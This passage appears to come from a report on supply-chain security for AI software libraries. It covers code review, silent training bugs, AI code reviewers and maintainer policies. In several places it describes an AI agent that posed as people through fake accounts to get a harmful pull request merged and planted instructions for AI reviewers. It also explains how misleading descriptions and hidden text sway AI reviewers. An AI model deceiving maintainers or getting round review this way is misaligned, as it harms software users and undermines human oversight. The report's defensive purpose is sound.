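Much machine-written code, such as the fixes that Edward Yang has Claude write for PyTorch, comes from people who want to help. The everyday difficulty is the time it takes to review this code. PyTorch receives about 50 pull requests a day. Demir had to run the code from one pull request and examine it again before he was sure of his conclusion, and nobody can do that 50 times a day. If agents make it easier to propose changes but not to check them, each change will get less attention, and a harmful one will be more likely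 to be accepted even if all the others are honest.

One response is to require contributors to disclose their use of AI. The kernel project also requires a person to take responsibility for every patch. Such rules help reviewers deal with honest contributors, who can explain what they checked and answer questions. They would not have exposed the July agent, because both of its accounts posed as people and Demir believed them. At most, the rules in such a case give a maintainer grounds to close a pull request once the pretence is discovered, without first proving that the code is harmful.

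Limits on newcomers would have been more of an obstacle. A project could, for example, accept a first contribution only if it fixes a problem that a maintainer has already confirmed. The July agent's accounts had no history with myNetwork, so such a rule might have stopped the pull request before anyone had to analyse it. An agent could get past the limit by making harmless contributions first, as GPT-6 Astra did.

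One objection is that honest beginners have no history either. They need more of a reviewer's help than experienced contributors do, but a project that turns them away will have fewer maintainers later. The July incident is another reason for caution. If the project had allowed only established contributors to comment, it would have kept out the second false account, but probably also Demir, who was a member of the public.

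Beginners also suffer when reviewers have too many pull requests to answer, as supporters of limits can point out. This justifies limiting how many changes a newcomer can have open at once, but not refusing newcomers altogether or restricting bug reports and warnings. A false warning wastes some of a maintainer's time, which is less serious than a false fix that can put harmful code on every user's machine.

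Vouching means that an existing member endorses a new one. In July the agent in effect vouched for itself, so an endorsement is useful only if it comes from someone the maintainer already knows. The Linux kernel project sensibly requires endorsements only for kernel.org accounts, so beginners can send patches without an endorsement. An agent that contributed well for long enough could truthfully say it had worked with the people vouching for it, and the video call would then be the main obstacle.

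A project like myNetwork may have nobody to vouch for contributors. Its maintainer can still refuse to merge anything he doesn't understand, no matter how many accounts recommend it, and can ask someone he knows to review a change that worries him.

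## Training faults and sabotage that went unnoticed

Most publicly known attacks on machine learning libraries have aimed to steal passwords and keys. The people who published harmful versions of LiteLLM, for example, wanted their victims' credentials and had no evident interest in what the victims' models computed. Sabotage of training or serving would instead leave the software running but make it produce a worse model or worse answers. The best-known allegation of such sabotage concerns an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and most of the other evidence comes from accidents.

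### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that a ByteDance intern had sabotaged the company's model training out of anger over how it allocated resources. According to the South China Morning Post, the posts described a cluster of more than 8,000 H100 chips and losses of tens of millions of dollars.

ByteDance confirmed part of the story on 19 October (Fortune, 2024). In a statement that Futurism quotes in translation, the company said an intern had "maliciously interfered" with training tasks in a research project of its commercial technology team. It said the interference had not affected its commercial projects, online business or large models.

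ByteDance had dismissed the intern, a doctoral student surnamed Tian, in August. In November it sued Tian in Beijing's Haidian District People's Court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. According to TechNode (2024), the company alleges that Tian tampered with code in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how resources were allocated. Insurance Journal's *China's ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) notes that it is unusual in China to sue an intern, especially for so much. The court accepted the suit, but no news outlet appears to have reported a judgment, so the tampering remains an allegation.

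The scale of the damage is also disputed. ByteDance called the figure of tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated", according to Fox Business' *Social media giant parent fires intern for 'maliciously' interfering with AI project*, and rejected the claim about 8,000 chips. It had a reason to play down the damage in October, but in court a month later it had the opposite incentive and still asked for only $1.1 million, which makes the larger figures less likely. However, it may have asked for what a court might plausibly award against a student rather than its full losses.

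If ByteDance's account is right, the company had given the intern access, so the intern needed no false identity, stolen token or careless reviewer. An earlier report by TechNode (2024) points out that technology companies often give interns critical roles, and calls for stronger security around them. In December 2024 a paper that Tian co-wrote won an award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Shenzhen Daily's *Ex-intern sued by ByteDance wins top AI paper award* (2024) reports that ByteDance had published the paper with Peking University. PyTorch's and vLLM's maintainers mostly judge people by their work, and a committee that did the same would have rated Tian highly.

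The alleged tampering spanned two months, and the dismissal came in August. A delay of weeks would not be surprising, since engineers must rule out many innocent explanations when training goes wrong. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of one company's training platform, where engineers took 34.7 hours on average to diagnose a failure serious enough to escalate.

### An average that was wrong for years

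A language model learns by predicting each token (a word or part of one) in its training text. The training program measures how wrong the predictions were, averages this "loss" over a batch of texts and adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. A large batch often doesn't fit in a chip's memory, so the program splits it into mini-batches, calculates the adjustment for each one (its gradient) and adds these up before changing the weights. This "gradient accumulation" should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once.

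In many training programs it was not. They calculated the average loss of each mini-batch and then took the average of those averages, which gives every mini-batch equal weight however many tokens it contains. Suppose that one mini-batch holds a short text and the other a long one:

| | Tokens | Total loss | Average loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short mini-batch | 10 | 30 | 3 |
| Long mini-batch | 90 | 90 | 1 |
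| Whole batch | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |

The correct average is 120 ÷ 100, or 1.2. The faulty method gives (3 + 1) ÷ 2, or 2. Each token in the short text then counts for 1/20 of the result instead of 1/100, five times the correct weight. Each token in the long text counts for 1/180, a little over half the correct weight. As a result, the model learns too much from short texts and too little from long ones.

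If both mini-batches had 50 tokens, the two methods would give the same result. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traces the error to programs for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which engineers pack texts together so that every mini-batch has the same number of tokens. The shortcut was harmless there, but it became an error when developers reused it for fine-tuning, where prompts and replies vary in length.

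Daniel and Michael (2024), in *Bugs in LLM Training*, credit a researcher named Zhaofeng with finding a problem with gradient accumulation in 2021. It remained in widely used software until October 2024, when Benjamin Marie rediscovered it. Marie found that training with gradient accumulation gave a higher loss than training on the full batch, although the two should have been equivalent.

Daniel and Michael, who develop the fine-tuning library Unsloth, reproduced this with batches of 16 texts divided in different ways. Other researchers had already found that the gap remained with more precise arithmetic, which counted against the popular theory that rounding caused it. When Daniel and Michael removed the division by the number of tokens, all the loss curves matched, which showed that the fault was in that step.

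They also offer a proof that the faulty loss is always higher, but the proof assumes that every text has the same total loss, whatever its length. Without that assumption, the faulty loss can be higher or lower than the correct one. If the long text in the table had an average loss of 3 and the short one an average of 1, the correct figure would be 2.8 and the faulty one would still be 2.

By 17 October 2024 Unsloth's developers had worked with Hugging Face on a fix for its trainers, but a user in the forum thread *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer?* reported a much inflated loss in version 4.46.1 of Transformers. Transformers now divides the loss by the number of predicted tokens across all the mini-batches, according to Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*. Hugging Face's Accelerate library, which runs training across several chips, gained a test for gradient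 accumulation and a worked example, according to its commit record *Give example on how to handle gradient accumulation with cross-entropy*.

Other projects took longer. The library verl, which is used to train models by reinforcement learning, fixed the error in November 2025. Two other training libraries, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, still had it when Limozin and colleagues published their paper in April 2026, more than four years after the error was first discovered.

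### A worse fault beside it

Limozin and colleagues found a second fault that did much more damage. DeepSpeed, a library for training large models on many chips, has a memory-saving mode that moves part of the work to the computer's main processor. Since September 2024, this mode had used only the gradient from the first mini-batch and silently dropped the gradients from the rest.

The researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on mathematics and general knowledge. It averaged 48.3 with both faults present, 49.1 with only the averaging fault corrected, 53.4 with only the DeepSpeed fault corrected, and 54.0 with both corrected. Training with verl, which has separate code and does not use DeepSpeed, gave 53.8. This is good evidence that the corrections were right.

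By then the faults had distorted published research. Several papers had reported that their new training methods beat the standard one, but they had measured the standard one with the faulty software. Once Limozin and colleagues corrected the software, the standard method beat every new method they evaluated on mathematics, by at least 3.8 points on one model and 22.2 on another. A weak baseline makes a new method look better, so the researchers who proposed these methods had little incentive to ask why their baseline scores were so low.

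### A month of worse answers from Claude

In August 2025 many users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had deteriorated. By the end of the month developers were sharing examples on Reddit, X and YouTube, and some suspected that the company was deliberately limiting quality, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic denied this and traced the complaints to three unrelated faults, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises:

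- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. It began on 5 August and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) dates its end to 4 September.
- A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted some of the output of three models, starting on 25 August. It lasted until 28 August for two of them and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.
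- A fault in the compiler, the program that translates a model's code for those chips, disturbed the step that shortlists the likeliest next tokens. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic said that detailed user reports had helped it find the faults, and admitted that its staff had taken too long to notice them. The faults overlapped and affected different models at different rates, so the complaints did not point to any one cause.

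In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, quality checks in more places and better tools for investigating users' reports. It had also added a test for unexpected characters in the output. The programmer Mike Hearn objected on Hacker News that there seemed to be no unit tests, which check one small function at a time. The published test for the compiler fault only printed its results, leaving a person to judge them. His criticism seems fair, because an evaluation of overall quality can easily miss a fault that affects a small share of answers, while a unit test can check one calculation exactly. But a unit test helps only if somebody thought to test that calculation on the right hardware.

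On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its coding agent, that limited the length of replies. Weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. InfoQ (2026) reports that wider tests during a later investigation found a 3% drop, and that Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

The investigation also covered a caching bug in the same product. Anthropic gave the pull requests behind the faults to its AI code reviewer to see whether it would have caught them. Claude Opus 4.7 found the caching bug when it could see enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is promising for AI review, but one bug, examined after people already knew something was wrong, is a very small test.

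### What accidents can tell us about sabotage

Nobody has suggested that any of these faults was deliberate. They show that review and ordinary tests can miss numerical errors for weeks or years, but they are not evidence that anyone has exploited this weakness.

A saboteur could choose where to put an error, which is an advantage over chance. But the accidents in this section are famous because they lasted, and there is no comparable list of errors that a test caught the same day. Someone planning a fault couldn't be sure that it would last rather than be caught quickly.

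The fault would also have to do enough harm to be worth the effort. The averaging error lowered scores by less than one point in Limozin and colleagues' tests, which is little harm for two years of work like Jia Tan's. Anthropic's faults were serious enough that users noticed them within weeks. The DeepSpeed fault shows that an error can be both large and long-lasting, since it lowered scores by about five points and lasted for about a year and a half.

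Sabotage of this kind would be hard to recognise even after someone found the fault. Limozin and colleagues repaired DeepSpeed by moving one function call. Programmers often make such mistakes, so a maintainer who found one would have no reason to suspect its author. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that there have been none.

### How often tests catch a silent error

Researchers call an error "silent" if the software gives wrong results without crashing or showing a warning. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) explains why no general test for such errors exists. A crash is a failure in any program, but the correct result depends on the function, its input and its purpose, so somebody has to define it for each case.

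Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Foundation Cracks*, examined 313 bug fixes made to Transformers and vLLM in 2024. About 37% of the Transformers bugs and 43% of the vLLM bugs produced wrong results without causing a crash. Only 14 of the 230 Transformers bugs (6%) made a test fail when they were introduced. This figure understates how well the tests work, because bugs that tests caught before the merge needed no later fix and so are missing from the sample.

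The reasons for the misses are more informative. Jiang and colleagues ran the Transformers tests against 139 of the bugs:

- For 32% of the bugs, no test ran the faulty function at all.
- For 42%, a test ran the function but not under the conditions that triggered the bug.
- For the remaining 26%, the tests ran all the faulty lines and still passed, often because they checked something superficial such as the size of the output.

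The last group shows that coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run, can mislead, because a coverage report would count those faulty lines as tested. Coverage can also be low. *Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that an automated testing tool reached 25% of PyTorch's lines and 27% of TensorFlow's within a total time limit of 12 hours. Those figures measure what the tool reached in that time, not the coverage of the projects' own tests.

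vLLM's developers often test their program by comparing its output with that of Transformers. This is a sensible way to find errors in vLLM, but as Jiang and colleagues point out, an error in Transformers could pass into vLLM with the tests' approval.

PyTorch's compiler, which rewrites a model so that it runs faster, is a common source of silent errors. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 296 problems that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority in the year to April 2025. In 57 of them (19%), a compiled model gave wrong output without warning. Five existing testing tools together detected 33.8% of the compiler bugs in the researchers' benchmark. The researchers' own tool, which uses a language model to vary existing tests, found 23 new bugs, 14 of which PyTorch's developers marked as high priority.

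Serving engines have similar problems. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) covers 929 bugs in five engines. According to *Beyond Microservices* (2026), more than 35% of them caused problems other than a crash, such as wrong output or a program that stopped responding.

### Checking against an independent answer

Engineers usually watch the loss during training, but a falling loss shows only that the model is learning something. In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues at Amazon tested three training frameworks with five recent models and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed a check for stable training.

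In one case, a framework loaded some of the weight matrices in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with rows and columns swapped. The matrices were square, so checking their dimensions could not reveal the mistake. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, then fell as it normally would. In another case, the training data for GLM-5.3-Flash marked the token that ends a reply to be ignored, so the model did not learn when to stop.

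Plumbline, the system they built, compares each part of training with an answer that the code under test did not produce. For example, it checks the prepared text against the model's official format and recalculates the loss with more precise arithmetic. Such comparisons were the first to find 29 of the 32 silent problems. Marie and Limozin and colleagues had also made their discoveries by comparing two calculations that should have agreed. *TTrace* (2025), another comparison tool, detected all 11 known silent bugs that its developers had reproduced in two Nvidia training libraries. It also found three new ones, which Nvidia confirmed.

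Comparing a calculation with a more precise version reveals a fault only if the comparison covers the faulty part. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) describes a small model whose training looked normal for 25 billion tokens before it began to go wrong. Recalculating the gradients of two layers more precisely shrank the overall gradient by a factor of more than 100 but left the model's outputs and loss exactly the same, so a test of the outputs would have missed the fault.

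Testing only the model also misses most of the places where errors occur. *torchtest2* (2026) presents a tool that checks a PyTorch model before training starts. The tool could not detect 15 of the 18 real silent training errors in a public collection because they were elsewhere, such as in the data loading, the compiler or the code that spreads work across chips. Wen and colleagues found that 27 of their 61 problems came from a framework's dependencies, so a team that reviewed only the framework's own code would have missed them.

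Wen and colleagues check a model's layers against a separate implementation, usually the one in Transformers. This check can't detect a mistake in that implementation if the framework under test uses the same code. They could not judge the layers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at all, because no separate implementation existed in the versions they tested. New models are the most likely to lack one, and they are also the models that teams are most eager to start training.

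## Which rules for reviewers and maintainers would have helped

A second reviewer adds protection only by noticing what the first one missed. Most projects' rules cover how many people must approve a change, who can approve it and how they get that power. How much those rules could have helped in the earlier cases depends partly on how often an attentive reviewer notices a flaw at all.

### How often reviewers find a planted flaw

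Larissa Braz of the University of Zurich led two online experiments on this. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them software professionals, to review a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. The change contained one of two flaws, and in both the code accepted user input without properly checking it. Participants did not know at first that the study was about security.

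In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people a code change with two other flaws and told some of them beforehand to look for security problems.

| Year | Planted flaw | Told to look for security problems | Found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Database query that a user can tamper with | No | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| 2021 | Negative quantity accepted as valid | No | 14 of 66 (21%) |
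| 2022 | Error message that reveals private data | No | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| 2022 | Outdated protection for passwords | No | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| 2022 | Error message that reveals private data | Yes | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| 2022 | Outdated protection for passwords | Yes | 25 of 41 (61%) |

The database flaw is a textbook example, which probably explains the high score. After the 2021 review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability and let them look again. Twenty more found it, and 60 still did not.

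In a 2022 study, telling reviewers to look for security problems made a large difference. Two other groups also got a security checklist, but did no better than the group that got only the instruction, even when the checklist covered only problems relevant to the change under review. A project could therefore gain more by asking one reviewer to think about sabotage than by giving every reviewer a longer checklist.

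The only participant who noticed the leaked data without being prompted worked at a bank that warns its staff about this mistake. Three participants who missed the password flaw said finding it was not their responsibility, and one of them assumed somebody else would do a separate security assessment.

These rates don't apply directly to PyTorch or the Linux kernel. The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code, and a maintainer who knows a library well should do better. But the flaws were of well-known types and nobody had disguised them, whereas a saboteur would try to hide theirs.

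Evidence from real projects is harder to interpret. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compares reviews in Google's Chromium OS that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one (516 and 374 respectively, according to *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024)). The researchers assembled the two groups in order to compare them, and neither group includes defects that nobody has found, so the 58% of reviews that caught a defect is not a detection rate.

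In the comparison, reviewers were more likely to miss a defect when a change touched many directories. Longer reviews were more likely to catch one, although a review may also run long because someone has found a problem and is waiting for a fix.

### What a second approval adds

Suppose each reviewer independently catches a particular flaw 30% of the time. Two reviewers would both miss it 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so at least one would catch it 51% of the time. A third reviewer would raise that to about 66%.

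If the attacker controls one of the two accounts, that account approves everything, so the chance of catching the flaw falls back to 30%, although the project's records still show two approvals. If the attacker controls both accounts, the chance is zero. An intruder controlled both accounts at LiteLLM in October 2026, using one engineer's stolen token to start a release and another's to approve it.

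Honest reviewers can also rely on each other to catch flaws. If one sees a colleague's approval and then reads carefully only half the time, that reviewer catches the flaw 15% of the time, and the pair catches it 1 − 0.7 × 0.85 = 40.5% of the time. The participant who expected a separate security assessment was relying on others in a similar way. Adding approvals therefore helps much less than making sure the approvers are real, separate people who actually read the code.

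A two-person review rule at xz would have required Lasse Collin to approve everything Jia Tan merged in 2023 and 2024. This might have helped by giving Collin a formal reason to ask why no test used the new "test" files, a problem Andres Freund noticed later. But Collin was already reading most of the ordinary source code, which never contained the code that activated the backdoor. The rule would also have taken more of Collin's time, which was what the project lacked most.

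Two-person review would probably have helped more against someone like the ByteDance intern, if the company's account is right. An insider who has to show each change to a colleague risks being questioned about it. Review would not have stopped the March attack on LiteLLM or the malicious torchtriton package, because in both cases the harmful code never went to a reviewer.

A stricter version of the rule would require two maintainers besides the author. A project as busy as vLLM could hardly do this for every change, but it could for the few that affect builds, releases or the loading of model files.

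Approval rules also work better when the people they restrict can't override them. Main Branch, a newsletter about GitHub, reports that until recently anyone with write access could dismiss a review that was blocking a merge. Administrators can now choose who can do this. A project that gives out write access freely has good reason to use the setting, because otherwise a contributor whose change a maintainer has rejected might ask a friend to dismiss the review, or do it from a second account.

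### AI reviewers

Software could do the extra code review that many projects can't find people to do. The best public evidence comes from the Linux kernel. In *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, Gushchin (2026), who works for Google, announced a system that uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to review every patch sent to the kernel's main mailing list. He tested it on 1,000 recent kernel bugs that developers had since fixed, and it found 53% of them.

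Human reviewers had missed all 1,000 bugs, so this figure measures what the system adds to human review. In the example above, a human reviewer catches 30 flaws out of 100. If an AI reviewer caught 53% of the remaining 70, the two together would catch about 67. Gushchin thinks some of the bugs were of kinds that nobody could spot by reading the code. The bugs were also accidents, so the result doesn't show how well the system would detect a flaw that someone was trying to hide from it.

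False alarms are harder to count. Sashiko's documentation estimates the rate at well under 20%, based on limited manual checks, and calls most of them debatable. Kernel developers disagree about whether this is good enough. According to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory management, wanted to make Sashiko's reviews mandatory there. He pointed out that about 60% of them found a real bug. Lorenzo Stoakes answered that this was the rate for whole reviews, not single comments. A review with one correct comment out of five counts toward the 60%, even though the other four wasted somebody's time.

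In *Everyone insane or what?*, a comment on LWN, however, pbonzini (2026) reports that most of the developers they had discussed it with found the false alarms acceptable. pbonzini adds that human maintainers raise false alarms too, but "we just call them questions instead". This is a fair point about a large project with paid staff, but a volunteer who works alone has less time for either kind of false alarm.

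Sorting the findings before sending them to a maintainer reduces this burden. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. That is about 16 per project, which a small team could plausibly read.

Misleading descriptions can also sway AI reviewers. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) gave eight of them about 1,000 changes that reintroduced known security flaws under misleading descriptions. The strongest rejected most of the changes, while weaker ones often approved them, sometimes after rejecting identical code with a different description. The researchers had removed the easiest cases, so the failure rates are higher than they would be on an ordinary mix. Stronger models have come out since,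 but a project that uses a cheap model may still be relying on a reviewer that is easily misled by a contributor's description.

Text hidden in a change can also give instructions to an AI reviewer, a weakness with no close human equivalent. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI should take over code inspection from people, but concedes that this weakness exists and that nobody has a complete defence. The agent that attacked myNetwork tried something similar in a bug report.

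According to the same paper, a model may overlook the kinds of mistake it tends to make itself, so a review by the model family that wrote the code is less independent than it looks. This matters more since September 2026, when GitHub began allowing administrators to let Copilot give one of the approvals that a project requires (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default, new commits cancel the approval, and administrators can limit it to certain files. A week earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to changes written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. A project that lets Copilot approve anything should at least exclude the changes that Copilot wrote.

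Using more AI reviewers does not solve this by itself. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a tier of Copilot that has eight agents examine one change and combines their findings. If each agent caught a flaw 30% of the time, the eight together would catch it 94% of the time if they were fully independent, but only 30% of the time if they all missed the same things. The real figure is presumably in between, and a project would learn more from two models made by different companies than from several copies of one.

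AI review looks worthwhile as an addition to human approval, especially for small libraries that get little human review. It is much less safe as a replacement, because an attacker can privately test a change against the same public model until it passes, which they can't do with a human maintainer.

### Named owners for sensitive files

Some projects, including PyTorch, block a change until a listed owner of the affected files approves it. At vLLM, any committer's approval is enough.

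The October attack on LiteLLM is the best evidence for the rule. The rule worked until the intruder used an owner's token to turn it off, and it would have been stronger if a second owner had to approve its removal.

Choosing which files need an owner's approval matters at least as much as choosing the owners. Collin never reviewed the folder with xz's automation settings, and test data is not an obvious entry on a list of sensitive files. At one time, PyTorch's CI maintainers could approve changes to the list of approvers. A sensible list would start with the files that control the other safeguards: the approval rules, the CI settings, the release scripts and the record of dependencies.

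Named owners offer less protection against sabotage of a model's training. The DeepSpeed fault that discarded most of each batch's gradients was caused by the position of one function call. A saboteur could look for a similar place in thousands of files, and no project can treat all of them as sensitive.

### Granting rights in stages and taking them back

Collin gave Jia Tan rights in stages, but this did not stop the attack. Each stage produced more evidence that Jia Tan was competent and reliable, because the harmful work began only in the last stage. Staging works well against impatient attackers, such as the people who asked an OpenJS project for maintainer status after contributing very little, but it mainly just delays patient ones.

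Collin limited the damage at xz by keeping sole control of the main website and his own code server. Withholding a right that a colleague doesn't need for daily work has almost no downside.

Stages also have to require something, unlike PyTorch's old arrangement, under which correcting a typo was enough to run code on its build machines.

Removing unused rights protects against the theft of an account whose owner has stopped paying attention to it. PyTorch expects candidates for its build and CI group to have a recent commit, but its procedure has no such condition for existing members. A yearly check would be easy to automate, and members who came back could ask for their rights again.

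Expiry dates are even more useful for keys. An attacker used LiteLLM's master key 136 days after it leaked. A 90-day limit would have disabled the key more than six weeks before the attack, without anyone having to revoke it. No expiry rule would have affected Jia Tan, who remained active throughout.

### The argument over identity

After the xz backdoor, many people's first thought was that a project should know who its maintainers are, and several of the cases offer some support for identity checks. ByteDance could sue its former intern because it knew who he was. The kernel's developers could find and re-examine the University of Minnesota's earlier patches because most had come from known names and addresses. Nobody can take action against Jia Tan, whose real identity is unknown. People who expect to answer to a court, or just to colleagues, have more reason to behave well than people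 who can abandon an email address.

Checks would also make sock puppets harder to run. If Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens were false identities, their operator only had to type some messages.

Opponents reply that the checks would exclude honest people. Some contributors use pseudonyms because their employer forbids outside work, they have been harassed, or their writing would attract their government's attention. Many of them have done good work for years. A strict rule would certainly exclude these people, but it might not improve security.

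The gain is uncertain because a verified name doesn't help against account theft. The two LiteLLM engineers and Jason Saayman of axios were who they claimed to be and would have passed any identity check, but attackers still used their accounts. A check at every login, or a device that the owner has to touch, addresses theft much more directly.

A volunteer who checks a passport over video also can't tell whether a government issued it to one of its own agents under a false name. If a state was behind Jia Tan, which remains a guess, it could probably have supplied such a passport. Even a contributor's real name reveals little about their intentions, as the ByteDance case suggests.

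Identity records can also harm the people they identify. The Linux kernel project removed Russian maintainers in 2024 because of their employers. A list of verified names and workplaces would help a government decide whom to pressure. The identity documents would also have to be stored somewhere, and they could be stolen.

Both sides have a case, but they are often talking about different people. Someone who sends patches doesn't need a verified name, because others can check the code. The power to publish a release to millions of machines is much harder to check, so it seems reasonable for a few colleagues to know who holds it, without having to publish the name. The kernel comes close to this by having colleagues vouch for an applicant, which avoids collecting documents.

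At xz, such a rule might have deterred a small team or a lone attacker. It would still have been unfair to some honest pseudonymous developers, who would have been allowed to contribute but not to publish.

### More maintainers, and money for them

Projects that depend on one person are usually advised to add maintainers, and that is how Jia Tan gained access to xz. The advice is still right, but it matters who joins and when. Collin looked for help when he was already exhausted, and only one person was offering. If xz had had three maintainers in 2022, two other people would have judged Jia Tan's promotion along with Collin, and Kumar could not have claimed that the project was stuck because of one man.

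Adding a second maintainer is the riskiest step, because the newcomer immediately holds half of the authority and nobody else is there to notice a problem. A small project could ask a developer from a Linux distribution that ships its code to be a third maintainer. These developers already have a reputation to lose and a reason to care about the package. Xz now has a Gentoo developer as a supporting maintainer.

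Few projects can expect volunteers to turn up on their own, and the work is growing. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning from writers for the ACM, a professional society for computing, that coding tools give maintainers more to review while many projects have no reliable funding. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey which found that low-quality AI submissions affect large projects most and that their maintainers rank burnout as their top concern. The survey doesn't show that small projects are safe, because large projects also have more people to share the load.

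With a day or two of paid time each week, Collin could have answered patches sooner, and the complaints of 2022 would have been less accurate. He might also have felt able to turn down help. But pay doesn't make people careful. The company behind LiteLLM had paid engineers, and they left an exposed key active for months. A funder who wants visible results may also push for more features and faster releases.

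Funders could get more security for their money by paying for review, for instance by hiring experienced developers to read changes and releases for several small libraries. This would give a lone maintainer an independent second reader without giving anyone new the right to publish. It would also cost far less than supporting every library an AI system depends on, although somebody would have to choose which libraries to review.

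### The right to refuse or delay

A project can state in writing that nobody is entitled to a merge, a release or a promotion by a certain date, and that any maintainer may postpone any of these without giving a reason. With such a policy, Collin could have sent strangers a link to it instead of an apology.

Delay would not have exposed Jia Tan in 2022, because there was nothing to find, but it is more useful against attacks that depend on speed. The AI agent's attempt on myNetwork lasted about a day and a half, so a rule that newcomers' changes wait a week would have given the maintainer time to ask someone he knew. Jia Tan's request to Ubuntu came only a day before Freund's warning, and Ubuntu was lucky that nobody rushed to grant it.

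Security fixes are the main difficulty with waiting periods, because a delay leaves users exposed to a flaw that attackers may already know. Every waiting rule therefore needs an exception for urgent changes, and a dishonest contributor will describe a change as urgent. The unfamiliar accounts that pressed Debian to take xz 5.6.1 did this. The safest exception would replace the waiting time with more reviewers, so that an urgent change gets extra attention immediately.

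Projects should also think at least as carefully about relaxing a safeguard for convenience as they do about changing code. LiteLLM loosened its approval rule for releases in the week of the October attack, though this may not have changed the outcome.

### How many projects follow such rules

There seems to be no official count of how many critical open-source projects follow these rules. The closest substitute is Scorecard, an OpenSSF tool that scores public repositories out of ten on various practices. Its code review check covers whether a project requires human review before merging, so a project that relied on Copilot's approvals alone would not meet it. OpenSSF scans about a million projects and publishes the results, but says it does not intend Scorecard as its definitive standard for every project.

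The average of 5.4 out of 10 that people often quote for those million projects comes from an analysis of only 1,500 repositories by the security company Chainguard, according to *OpenSSF Scorecard Average for Critical Projects* (2026), a personal web page that checks such claims. The overall score also combines many practices, so an average can't show how many projects require review. In May 2026, for example, OpenSSF's own web application for Scorecard got 10 for code review but 7.4 overall (OpenSSF, 2026).

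Sonatype found that code review was the Scorecard practice most closely associated with fewer known vulnerabilities, which is some evidence that the check measures something useful. But this is a correlation in older data about accidental flaws, and projects that insist on review probably do other things well too. Scorecard can count approvals, but it can't show whether the approvers are independent of each other or even real. It also mostly can't measure identity checks, expiring rights or how many people could take over from a maintainer.

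### What European law asks

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and devices sold in the EU. It treats "open-source software stewards" separately from manufacturers. A steward is an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Foundations like the one that hosts PyTorch and vLLM are obvious candidates.

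The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) requires stewards to have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development, proper handling of vulnerabilities and voluntary reporting by developers. According to an OpenSSF guide, stewards do not have all the obligations of manufacturers, but they must still report vulnerabilities and cooperate with the authorities.

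Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and the full technical rules follow in December 2027, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a page from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre. The duties cover severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. According to TechTarget, the duties apply to stewards as well as manufacturers, and severe incidents include introducing malicious code into a product.

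The harmful LiteLLM release came less than six weeks after that date. If the company sells its gateway in the EU, it probably had to report the attack. Reporting an attack warns other users sooner, but it can't prevent the harmful release.

Collin would have had no duties as a steward under the Act, because he was a private person maintaining a hobby project and stewards are organisations. Companies that sell products containing xz are responsible for those products' security, so they may have to look more closely at libraries like his, and some may decide to pay for the work. The Act requires the foundations to have a policy, but it does not prescribe two-person review, identity checks or any other rule about who may merge.

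## Which checks on builds and releases would have helped

Jia Tan kept the code that activated the xz backdoor out of the public source, and the March 2026 attackers uploaded their versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. A check on the finished package could have exposed the malicious code in both cases, but better review of pull requests would not have, because the code was never in a pull request.

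### Comparing a release with its source

Anyone can check a package against its public source without the project's help. They download and unpack the package, fetch the public source with the same version label, and compare the two file by file. Any file that exists only in the package, or that differs from the public copy, needs an explanation. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommends this check to people who use AI libraries.

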